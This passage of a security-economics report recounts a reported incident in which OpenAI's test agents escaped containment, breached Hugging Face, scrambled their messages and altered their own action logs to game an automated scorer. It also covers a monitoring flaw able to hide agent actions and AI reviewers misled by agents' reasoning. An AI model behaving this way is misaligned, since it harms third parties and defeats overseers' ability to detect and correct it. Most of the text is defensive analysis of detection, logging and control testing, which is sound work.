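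A simple search of Hugging Face's own logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually found, because the agents had compressed, split and scrambled their messages. The investigators recovered the rest after working out the key to the scrambling. A recorder that discarded unreadable traffic would have lost that evidence.

The investigators used these records to establish the order of events, the credentials they needed to cancel and the extent of the damage. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to hacking tests. Network records ruled out a bulk copy of one internal database, and published software packages still matched their expected hashes. Without this evidence, Hugging Face would have had to warn many more customers that their data might have been stolen.

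The total covers only the actions that investigators could recover, and the number of others is unknown. Hugging Face also couldn't tell from the logs at first who owned the attackers, and it still didn't know which model was behind the attack when it announced the break-in.

The two companies' accounts also differ about changes to a private code repository. OpenAI says its agents modified the repository and opened a draft change that triggered automated checks, before the change was closed and its branch deleted. Noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. The deletion may explain the difference, but an investigator would want to check the repository's audit log to confirm this.

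### The independent review

The action log was weak evidence of the agents' motives. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and concluded otherwise. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their view that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept the answers as honestly obtained. As part of that effort, the agents worked on altering the logs of their own actions.

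This supports the earlier suggestion to keep the reasoning text for a few weeks. Removing the solutions from Hugging Face might have solved the problem if the agents were only trying to get them, but agents trying to deceive the scorer might have looked for another way to do it.

METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Their review focused on the week of 7 to 13 July, which works out to around 10,000 messages a day on a server meant for distributing software packages. That would have been an obvious signal for an alert on unusual numbers of write requests, although OpenAI hasn't published the server's normal traffic.

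The volume made the review difficult. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the three-person team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The team found it unreliable for this work but considered a manual analysis impossible in the time available. They didn't notice the model lying to them, but weren't confident they would have caught it. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the AI analysis was often swayed by the agents' reasoning and was "very credulous". Hugging Face had the advantage of using a model from a different company, although that alone wouldn't prevent the model from being misled by the text it analyzed.

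OpenAI also limited the review to the week of the attack, which leaves out the observation in May, the decision on 27 June and the response on 19 July. As a result, no comparable outside review covers the period in which OpenAI had warnings and didn't act on them, and the public account of those decisions comes from OpenAI.

### Whether the new monitoring would have been faster

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the first theft of data, the page would have come by early on 10 July. The claim is plausible because by then the agents had been on the internet for two days and were openly discussing their plans in text that such a monitor reads.

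But this is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company has published no test to support it. OpenAI doesn't say whether it replayed the original activity through the monitor, how many false alarms the monitor would have raised that week, or which action would have triggered the page. OpenAI also improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour after studying this incident. A monitor should do well on a case its designers have examined, but the next attack may look different.

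OpenAI did test its auto-review tool on transcripts from the incident. With this tool, a second model checks each tool call that needs extra permissions before the call runs. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. This is better evidence than an estimate alone, but it concerns a different tool, and OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for auto-review either.

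METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to review its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI had finished expanding it, so their findings don't show whether the claim about the newer version is true.

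Paging staff in time would have helped only if they had then paused the test, and they did not pause it after the 27 June alert. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after severe alerts addresses that failure more directly than a better monitor would.

### Other incidents and who noticed first

The table adds two incidents from later disclosures. It lists the events at OpenAI separately because different signals revealed them. "Owner" means the company running the agents.

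| Incident | Began | First noticed | By whom | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet through the package server | 26 May | Around the same time | Owner | 5 August |
| OpenAI's agents take over the package server | 26 June | 27 June (port sweep); 5 July (takeover) | Owner | 5 August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | Victim | 16 July |
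| OpenAI's agents break into its cloud systems | 19 July | 19 July | Owner | 5 August |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | April onwards | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |
| An OpenAI model gets past internet limits during training | 20 September | By 25 September | Apparently the owner | By 25 September |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). About three months or more passed between the first test and the announcement, but detection may have taken less time, because Anthropic may have known before it announced the breaches. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the September case, in which OpenAI stopped the affected training run. Axios adds that Meta also reported a model hacking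 real systems during testing, but gives no date and doesn't say who noticed.

In the first, second and fourth rows, the owner noticed because the agents were misusing its own systems. When the agents attacked another company, that company noticed first, and the owner found out a week later from an investigation into something else. This is only one case, but there is good reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, because most of an owner's alarms are on its own machines and detect little once an agent is working from someone else's. Outbound traffic is one of the few signals the owner still has.

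Disclosure also took much longer than detection in some cases. OpenAI's staff saw the internet access in May, but the company disclosed it publicly only in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the first administrator flaw to the package server software's maker on 6 July, but it did not publicly warn other companies using the same software about what its agents were doing.

These incidents are a selected sample, so their average detection time would not be a reliable estimate for all incidents. The table leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed, which makes detection look faster than it is. Small incidents that an owner caught and stopped within minutes may also be missing because they never became public, and that would make detection look slower. We can't tell from the published cases which effect is larger.

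There may be many unpublished cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 study, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping test environments, inventing results or covering their tracks. US congressman Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that he couldn't know whether the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents voluntarily.

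The sample is also narrow. Every case in the table involves an AI developer training or testing its own models, and in the July tests OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. A company whose agents answer customers would usually face less capable attacks, but it would probably also have fewer security staff and less experience recognising what an agent is doing.

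## Comparing the speed of detection with the cost of prevention

An owner with a limited budget has to decide whether to spend the next dollar on catching attacks sooner or on preventing more of them. The better choice depends mainly on how fast the damage grows and how often detection misses an attack.

### The time-based rule

One way to compare the two is to measure both in units of time. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, presented this approach to security practitioners and vendors. In a later magazine article, Schwartau gives its central rule:

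*P* > *D* + *R*

*P* is the time an attacker needs to get past the protection, *D* is the time the owner needs to detect the attack, and *R* is the time the owner needs to respond. If *P* is larger than *D* + *R*, the owner stops the attack before it succeeds.

Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window. One hammer blow breaks the window, so *P* is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the police take about two minutes to arrive, which leaves the robbers 121 seconds. He calls this the exposure time, and the owner can then ask how much jewellery a robber could carry off in that time. Schwartau recommends assuming that *P* is zero for computer networks too, because nobody can measure how long a firewall will hold.

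In Schwartau's network example, detection takes ten seconds. Notifying someone takes two minutes, that person needs five more to reach a computer, and the repair takes another two. Detection is only 2% of the nine minutes and ten seconds total, so a faster detector would hardly help. Schwartau says notification alone can take up to 64 hours, the time from five o'clock on a Friday afternoon to nine on Monday morning.

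The July break-in provides a real value for *P*. OpenAI reports that its agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face would have had to detect the agents and respond within that time to prevent that access. The agents were still active at least 38 hours after they first ran code there.

If attacks start at random times of day, staff who review alerts once a day and take an hour to respond would stop the agents within 13 hours only half the time. OpenAI's new targets allow about an hour to notify staff and decide whether to pause, which would leave about 12 of those 13 hours.

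The value of *P* depends on which harm the owner wants to prevent, so the owner should apply the rule to each kind of harm separately. Before any agent ran code at Hugging Face, one of them published a dataset file that caused a server to return some of the company's own production credentials. No alert could have kept those credentials secret, although a fast response could have cancelled them before the agents used them. Owners should also plan for less than thirteen hours, because the agents spent part of that time discovering techniques. Other agents then reproduced one of those techniques, and an attacker who already knows how to get in will probably be faster.

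There is little evidence on how often owners meet the rule. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, searched a public database of breaches and found 1,795 cases of hacking or malware. Only 150 had an exact time to discovery, which averaged 198 days. Five had an exact time for the first theft of data, between two days and two months after the break-in. Four of those five also had an exact time to discovery, and in all four the data was stolen before the break-in was discovered. Four cases are too few to show much, and thefts that an owner stops in time seldom become public breaches.

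Farhang and Grossklags built a mathematical model in which the defender resets the system at regular intervals. For an agent, this could mean ending the session and replacing its keys every hour, which would limit the damage from an undetected attack.

### Expected yearly cost

Schwartau's rule shows whether a response is fast enough, but not what a slow one costs. For that, an owner can estimate

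expected yearly cost = incidents per year × loss per incident at containment + yearly cost of the controls

The support company has two serious incidents a year. Suppose that each one leaks 1,000 customer records a minute, five times the rate used earlier, and that each record costs the company $10. The loss grows by $10,000 a minute and stops at $5 million, when half of the million records have gone. That takes eight hours and 20 minutes. The company is considering two controls, again with invented figures:

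- Detection costs $150,000 a year. A rule pauses the session and contains the theft in two minutes, after a loss of $20,000.
- Prevention means that a person approves each new destination before any data goes there. At 90 requests a day and $10 of staff time per request, this costs $328,500 a year. It stops 80% of the serious incidents.

With neither control, the company loses $10 million a year. With detection alone, assuming it never misses, the company loses $20,000 in each of two incidents a year and pays $150,000 for the control, a total of $190,000. Under the same assumption, adding approvals costs more than it saves, because reducing incidents from 2 to 0.4 a year saves only $32,000 in losses while the total rises to $486,500.

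Real detectors do miss attacks, and a missed attack costs the full $5 million. If detection misses 10%, the average loss per incident is

0.9 × $20,000 + 0.1 × $5,000,000 = $518,000

Nearly all of that comes from the missed attacks. Detection alone now costs the company $1,186,000 a year, and both controls together cost $685,700, so adding prevention again saves money. The table shows the same calculation for a slower response and for a case where the entire loss occurs in the first second.

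| Case | Detection only | Detection and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Contained in two minutes, none missed | $190,000 | $486,500 |
| Contained in two minutes, 10% missed | $1,186,000 | $685,700 |
| Contained in one hour, none missed | $1,350,000 | $718,500 |
| Contained in one hour, 10% missed | $2,230,000 | $894,500 |
| Loss complete in the first second | $10,150,000 | $2,478,500 |

Approvals without detection cost $2,328,500 in every case, because each attack that gets through causes the full $5 million loss. This is the cheapest choice only in the last row, where detection costs $150,000 and saves nothing. Even there, the company would want some detection, because it has to know about a theft to warn its customers. The formula doesn't include that benefit.

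Approvals are worth adding to detection when the average loss per incident exceeds about $205,000. Losses reach that level if containment takes longer than about 21 minutes or, with two-minute containment, if detection misses more than 3.7% of attacks (one in 27). At two serious incidents a year, a detector with that miss rate would miss one about every 13 years. That is too rare for the company to measure the rate from experience, so it has to estimate it from staged attacks.

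The table also assumes that approvals stop 80% of the attacks that detection would miss. If the two controls shared a weakness, and approvals stopped only attacks that detection would have caught, the total cost with 10% missed would be $1,482,500, more than using detection alone would cost.

Limiting session length may be a better use of money than requiring approvals. If the harness ended every session after an hour and cancelled its keys, a missed theft would cost $600,000 instead of $5 million, provided the attacker couldn't start again. Detection that missed 10% of thefts would then cost a total of $306,000 a year, excluding the cost of the time limit, and adding approvals would raise that to $509,700. Support sessions have only 20 tool calls, so few customers would notice the limit.

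The $150,000 estimate for detection is based on a strict alert threshold. At a 1% false alarm rate, reviewing the false alarms alone would cost $730,000 a year. The two-minute figure is based on pausing the agent automatically. If the agent kept running while a person spent ten minutes reviewing the alert, each detected incident would cost at least $100,000.

### The Gordon–Loeb limit

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. In their model, *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. After the firm spends *z* dollars, an attack succeeds with probability *S*(*z*, *v*). The firm should choose the *z* that makes

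[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

as large as possible, which is the loss it avoids minus the money it spends. It should stop when one more dollar of spending would save exactly one dollar of expected loss.

The answer depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. Gordon and Loeb analysed two families of functions, in which α and β measure how well the money works:

- *S* = *v* / (α*z* + 1)^β
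- *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1)

For both families they proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*. It is often much lower. In one of their examples, α is 0.00001, β is 1, *L* is $400,000 and every attack succeeds without extra security. The firm should spend $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss, which halves the chance of a breach. A second $100,000 would reduce that chance from a half to a third and cut the expected loss by only about $67,000.

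The result assumes a single period, a single threat and a loss of fixed size. It also assumes that there are no fixed costs, so even the first dollar buys some protection, and that each further dollar buys less. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because the model treats the firm as risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. They left open whether the limit holds for other functions, and later work found that relaxing one of their conditions can raise the best level of spending to as much as 100% of the expected loss.

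In the running example, the limit happens to give the same answer as the table. If detection contains thefts in two minutes but misses 10% of them, the company expects to lose $1,036,000 a year. Approvals cost 32% of that, just under the limit. If detection misses none, the expected loss falls to $40,000, and approvals cost eight times that. The direct calculation is still the better guide, because the company can't buy a tenth of an approval system and get a tenth of the benefit, and because its loss depends on how quickly it responds.

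The assumption of risk-neutrality matters more here. A company that has two incidents a year and misses 10% of them will lose $5 million about once every five years. If it couldn't survive that loss, it should spend more than the average loss would justify.

Gordon and Loeb show that a weak spot isn't always the best place to spend money. In their second family of breach-probability functions, very vulnerable information may not be worth extra protection, because even heavy spending barely reduces the risk. This may be true of an allowlist for an agent that browses the web, and keeping private data away from that agent is probably a better investment.

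### Industry figures for detection time and breach cost

IBM and the Google-owned security firm Mandiant publish annual figures on breaches. Both sell security services, so they benefit when customers worry about slow detection.

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, close to the invented limit of $5 million. The figure comes from a study of 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute conducted the study, and IBM sponsored it and analysed the results. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, the first rise in five years. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) divides this total into 183 days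 to identify the breach and 64 to contain it.

Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.65 million, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. These averages don't establish that speed caused the difference, although SecureWorld attributes almost all of it to speed. A breach that affects more systems probably costs more and also takes longer to clean up, so a company that halved its detection time might save much less than $1.33 million.

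The same problem affects IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which attributes savings of $1.93 million per breach to AI and automation in security work. Organisations that buy these tools may also have larger security teams and better records. The article gives an average cost of $5.89 million for a prompt injection incident but does not report how many such incidents the study included.

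Mandiant reports a much shorter time. In the cases it investigated in 2025, attackers spent a median of 14 days in a victim's systems before detection, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The median for espionage was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%, often to demand a ransom (Mandiant, 2026, *M-Trends 2026 Report*).

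Mandiant's 14 days and IBM's 183 days don't contradict each other. Mandiant's figure is a median, while IBM's is a mean, which a few very long breaches can raise a great deal. The companies also studied different victims, and neither figure is specific to AI agents.

The support company would lose the same amount under both figures. The hypothetical theft reaches its limit in eight hours and 20 minutes, so a company that took 14 days to notice would lose the full $5 million each time, just as it would if the theft were instant. An owner gets the savings from detection shown in the table only by detecting attacks far faster than the typical victim in these reports. That speed is realistic for an agent whose every action passes through one harness and one proxy, but the owner has to build that setup.

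Some attackers have also become faster. Criminal groups that break into companies often pass their access to a second group, which steals data or demands a ransom. Mandiant found that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group may not act immediately, but an owner can no longer count on a working day to deal with a minor alert.

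Other attackers stay hidden for much longer, an average of 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives attackers continuing access. That is four weeks longer than the one-year storage lock suggested for the support company, so an owner who expects spies should lock the action log for longer.

### What prevention costs in blocked tasks and approvals

Gordon and Loeb's example of perfectly secure information is a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, where nobody can use it. Ordinary preventive controls restrict use less severely, but they still cause some legitimate tasks to fail and delay others.

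OpenAI's training runs in May show how a block can stop a task and then cause further trouble. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was "effectively blocked", in OpenAI's words, though not intentionally. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. Four days later, another agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload the file. Notes like this grew into the agents' first message board. Agents trained while that board existed set up a second one on 8 July and used it in the attack on Hugging Face.

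These cases don't show that open access would have been safer. On 13 May an agent with internet access needed the same protein file, couldn't find it either, and resorted to using somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credential. An easier remedy is to check before a task starts that the agent can reach everything it needs, and to let it report that a task is impossible without counting that as a failure.

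A few training tasks can't show how often a block would stop ordinary work, but an owner can measure that before turning the block on. While the egress proxy is in log-only mode, staff can count the sessions in which it would have refused a connection and check how many of those were legitimate. If a block would stop 1% of the support company's sessions, staff would have to help 200 customers a day. At $10 each, that would cost $730,000 a year, more than twice as much as the approvals.

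At ten minutes each, 90 approval requests a day take 15 hours of work, or two full shifts every day of the year. The $328,500 doesn't include customers' time. If nobody is on duty at 3 a.m., a customer with a new email address waits until morning for an answer.

The reviewers would handle 32,850 requests a year, and only about two would belong to a serious attack. After approving some 16,000 harmless requests, a reviewer may well approve the next one without reading it, much as Axelsson expected operators to stop trusting an alarm that is usually false. With two-minute containment and 10% of attacks missed, approvals are worth their cost only if they stop at least 32% of serious attacks. The assumed 80% leaves some room for reviewers to become less careful, but an owner should test that figure, for example by adding staged requests to the queue.

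Weak prevention can also lead to much harsher restrictions later. After OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, it first cut off all outbound network access for the affected research environment. It later removed the environment's package server, which some of the work there had depended on for software packages.

### Which actions to block, delay, or allow and watch

An owner can use Schwartau's rule and the cost formula to sort an agent's possible actions. For each kind of action, the owner estimates how long it would take to do serious harm and compares that with the time needed to detect it and respond. The owner also needs to know how often legitimate tasks require the action.

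- **Allow and watch** an action if staff or an automatic rule can stop it, or reverse it, before the harm becomes serious.
- **Delay** an action if the harm would come too quickly for that but legitimate tasks need it. The delay has to last at least as long as detection and response.
- **Block** an action if the harm would come too quickly and legitimate tasks almost never need it. Also block it if the company could not survive missing a single case.

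For the support company, the result might look like this:

| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the signed-in customer's parcel | Allow and watch | One record at a time does little harm |
| Send a short email to the address on file | Allow and watch | A mistake reaches only the customer |
| Send more than 100 KB to a new recipient | Delay until a rule has checked the session | Nobody can recall the data, but some customers need it |
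| Change a customer's email address | Delay for a day and notify the old address | The real customer has time to object |
| Delete a customer's account | Allow and watch if staff can restore it for 30 days; otherwise delay | A recovery period makes the action reversible |
| Connect to a site that is not on the allowlist | Block | Support agents need only four destinations |
| Request the machine's cloud key | Block | No support task needs it, and the key may open many other systems |

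Delaying messages can make detection useful even when a loss would be instant. Suppose one email can carry all 500,000 records, as in the last row of the cost table. If the harness holds every large message to a new recipient until the detection rule has run, the thefts the rule catches cause no loss. With 10% missed, the company's yearly total is $1,150,000 plus the cost of the delays, compared with $10,150,000 if detection runs after the message has gone. Adding human approvals would reduce the total further, to $678,500, because they would stop some of the thefts the rule missed. These totals depend on the rule working as well before the message leaves as it would afterwards, which is plausible here because the harness already has the recipient, the size and the number of records the agent has read.

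An automatic delay is far less of a burden than an approval when the check finds nothing wrong. The customer waits two minutes for a long order history, and no staff have to read the request.

The company should sort the actions again whenever its response time changes. A $200 refund may be safe to allow on a Tuesday afternoon, when somebody can review an alert within ten minutes and stop the payment before the bank processes it. If nobody works at weekends, an agent could issue such refunds for 64 hours before anyone intervened. From Friday evening, the company should either hold those refunds in the harness until Monday or pay somebody to be on call.

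## Testing the controls before relying on them

The savings in the cost table depend on figures such as two-minute containment and a 10% miss rate, which an owner can only know by measuring them. The assessor can be an employee, but shouldn't be someone who built the controls. The six tests below use the support company's limits. Other owners will need different limits, and should write them down before testing so that nobody adjusts one to fit the result.

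| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| 1. Try to delete and overwrite a log record with the agent's credentials | The original record remains, with the same hash, and staff receive an alert |
| 2. Stop the log recorder | Staff receive an alert within three minutes; the agent can't send email while logging is down, and stops completely after 15 minutes |
| 3. Send harmless data to an unlisted destination | Nothing arrives; the alert and the page go out within one minute, and the session loses its network access within two |
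| 4. Compare a day's action log with the egress proxy's records | Every mismatch has an explanation that another record confirms |
| 5. Restore and verify an old log | Staff restore a day from 11 months ago within four hours; it passes every check, and an altered copy fails |
| 6. Run a drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday | The person on call answers within five minutes and stops every agent in the test group within 30 |

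### Altering the log and stopping the recorder

The assessor needs the list of credentials that the agent holds or could obtain. On the harness's machine, the assessor writes a test record by the normal route, notes its hash and version number, and then uses each credential in turn to try to:

- delete that version of the record;
- save a different record under the same name;
- shorten the retention period or change the storage settings;
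- turn off the alert for a silent recorder.

The log account should refuse every request except possibly the second. The recorder's credential must allow it to add files, so S3 may accept the new record as a later version, and the assessor must check that the first version is intact. The assessor should then repeat the deletion with a log administrator's credentials, since an attacker might steal those too. The assessor should run these tests in the real log account, because a copy may have different settings. The test records should be small and clearly labelled, because nobody can remove them until the lock ends.

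The assessor should end the recorder program in one test and, in another, leave it running but withdraw its credential. Withdrawing the credential simulates its expiry, when the recorder may still look healthy on its own machine. During each failure, a test agent tries to look up a parcel, which should work, and to send an email, which shouldn't. When logging resumes, the records held on disk should arrive with no sequence numbers missing. If a crash kept a record from being written, Sharif's format requires a recovery record that documents the gap.

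### Timing the alert, the page and the cut-off

For the third test, the company needs a web address that it owns and has left off the allowlist. The data can be random text with a test label. The request has to come from the agent's own environment, because a staff laptop may use a different route. The assessor records when:

1. the request left the agent;
2. the alert rule fired;
3. the on-call person's phone rang;
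4. the session made its last successful connection.

The time from 1 to 2 is the detection time, and the time from 2 to 4 is the response time. The proxy should refuse the test request, so the unlisted server can't be used to time the cut-off. The session should therefore also send a few bytes once a second to another test address that is temporarily on the allowlist. The last message to arrive there marks the cut-off.

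If a single refused connection only puts a session on the next day's review list, without paging anyone, the assessor will have no alert to time. The assessor should then use a pattern that the company's rules treat as severe, such as requests to ten unlisted addresses in one session. The test should also cover each tool server and a direct connection to an IP address. If any of the data reaches its destination, the test fails, however quickly the alert went out.

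### Explaining every mismatch

Suppose each of the support company's 20,000 daily sessions sends one email. The assessor compares the email calls in the action log with the proxy's connections to the mail service, using these invented figures:

| Entries | Number | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| In both records | 19,948 | |
| Only in the action log | 52 | 40 calls that a policy refused; 12 emails that shared another email's connection |
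| Only in the proxy's records | 45 | 44 retries after a timeout; 1 unknown |

Comparing totals is not enough, because the 20,000 calls and 19,993 connections differ by only seven even though there are 97 mismatches. The test fails until somebody identifies the unknown connection, because a serious theft at this company could consist of a single email.

The assessor should list the acceptable explanations for unmatched entries beforehand, with the record that would confirm each one. For example, a retry needs a timeout in the log for the same session. Otherwise staff can attribute almost any unmatched entry to a retry. The assessor should also compare the sizes of matched entries, allowing for email encoding. A connection that carried twice the logged size needs an explanation.

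To test the comparison, the assessor can send one email through the proxy without using the harness, and remove one entry from the copy of the log that staff will use. Staff should find both discrepancies without a hint. If the company can get the mail provider's log, staff should include it in the comparison to catch any use of a stolen mail key.

### Restoring an old log

The assessor chooses the day, so that staff can't prepare it. They restore the log to a separate machine and verify each session. Sharif's procedure has five checks:

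1. The first record has no predecessor and no previous hash.
2. Each later record contains the correct hash of the one before it.
3. Any signatures are valid.
4. The times never go backwards.
5. Each record names the previous record as its parent.

A log can pass all five checks with a whole day missing if somebody recomputed the hash chain afterwards. The assessor should get the number of records and the latest hash directly from an independent witness and compare them with the restored log.

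Next, the assessor changes one character in a copy of the record and runs the same checks. A broken verifier might accept every record, and only testing it with a bad one would reveal the fault. AERF (2026), a project that defines signed receipts for agents' actions, supplies a sample receipt for this test with one digit changed in a claim number.

Finally, staff should pick one email from the restored day and work out who received it, which customer it was for and which rule allowed it. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person and open to challenge afterwards. Trying to answer these questions may also reveal a lost decryption key or a renamed field, which a hash check might miss.

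### A drill outside working hours

Only the assessor and one manager should know when the drill will happen. A test agent reads 30 fake customer records and emails them to an address the company controls. The rule should pause the session. The person on call has to confirm the alert, preserve the evidence and stop the whole test group without asking a manager. The assessor steps in before anyone warns customers or shuts down the real agents.

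To confirm that the agents have stopped, the assessor should check the cloud provider's list of running machines instead of relying on the stop command's report. That report could miss an agent, as OpenAI's first shutdown did in July. In a second drill, the first person on call deliberately doesn't answer the page, which should then go to someone else.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a detector catches all 30 staged attacks in a test. If its true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is

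(1 − *p*)³⁰

A control with a 9.5% miss rate has a 5% chance of completing thirty trials without a miss. Thirty trials without a miss therefore put the upper limit on the true miss rate at about 10%, with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same limit.

Thirty trials without a miss are too few for the support company, because they are consistent with both a miss rate of zero and one of 9.5%. Detection alone would cost $190,000 a year at the lower rate and about $1,136,000 at the higher one. Human approvals are worth adding if the miss rate exceeds 3.7%, and the company would need 80 trials without a miss to show that its rate is below that.

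| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no miss | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 3.7% | 80 | 127 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

Repeating one attack 30 times doesn't give 30 independent trials, because a rule that catches it once will probably catch it every time. If the 30 trials are six attacks repeated five times each, they may be worth little more than six trials, which leave an upper limit of 39%.

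The same calculation applies to response times. Three night drills without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%, so drills are much better at finding faults than at proving reliability. The company can automate the third test and run it daily to get 365 timed results a year for that one scenario.

False alarm rates are much easier to measure, because harmless sessions are plentiful. Supporting a claim of fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 sessions takes about 300,000 harmless sessions without an alert. The support company handles that many sessions in 15 days.

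### Why familiar test cases overstate performance

These limits are valid only if the staged attacks resemble the ones the company will face. Test cases usually come from past incidents and published attacks, which the people who wrote the alert rules have often studied.

If a detector catches every familiar kind of attack but only half of the unfamiliar ones, and a fifth of future attacks are unfamiliar, it will miss 10% of future attacks. A test with 299 familiar attacks would produce no misses and an apparent upper limit of 1% on the miss rate. More tests of the same kind would lower the apparent limit without making it more accurate. Zavrak's detector likewise scored much higher when the test reused tasks from its training data.

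The company can reduce the problem by freezing the rules and then having somebody who hasn't seen them write new attacks. It should report those results separately from the results on familiar cases. Once the designers have used a new attack to improve a rule, that attack counts as familiar. Incidents at other companies after the freeze are also good test cases, because nobody could have tuned the rules to them. The miss rate from new attacks is the better estimate, but it may still be too low because no test can sample behaviour that nobody has thought of.

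### What laws and standards require

An owner can comply with some of the main rules on logging and still fail most of these tests.

| Rule | Logs | Log integrity | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Required for high-risk systems | Not mentioned | Monitoring required, but no automatic alerts |
| NIST SP 800-53, AU-9 | Covered by related controls | Required | Required when someone tampers with the log |
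| NIST SP 800-53, SI-4 | Monitoring records | Not its subject | Required at the moderate and high levels |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Under discussion | Under discussion | Not among its questions |
| AIUC-1 | Mandatory | Optional, in one published copy | Monitoring, with no time limit for alerts in the published summaries |

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include some used in employment, education and access to essential services. An agent that tracks parcels probably isn't high-risk. According to the current text of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and allow the company using the system to monitor it. *Article 12* lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems. For other systems,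 AAI Institute's *Record Keeping* advises using the risk assessment to decide what to record.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for companies that use the systems. Article 26 also requires those companies to monitor the system's operation and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk. None of the three articles requires write-once storage, hash chains or an alert on outbound traffic. Article 15, on cybersecurity, comes closer because it calls for measures, where appropriate, to detect and respond to certain attacks.

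The duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July. The law firm summary *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates for the chapter sections that contain all three articles:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

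Both versions of Sharif's draft still give the date as August 2026. They also claim that Article 12 requires logs to follow recognised standards, but the article's current text has no such requirement. A standard is in preparation, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists secure storage and access controls among the draft standard's requirements.

NIST's SP 800-53 is more demanding. US federal agencies have to apply it, and many companies choose to. It sorts systems into three levels by how much harm a failure would do. AU-9, the control on protecting audit records, applies at every level, but the baseline includes separate storage and cryptographic protection only at the high level. Write-once media is optional at all three. SI-4, the control on system monitoring, also applies at every level. From the moderate level up, it includes watching outbound traffic for unusual activity and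 alerting named staff to signs of compromise.

NIST has no finished requirements specifically for agents' logs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to link each action to a person's approval. Their paper requests comments on a possible project whose first phase would exclude external agents from untrusted sources. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session planned for 10 November on the next steps.

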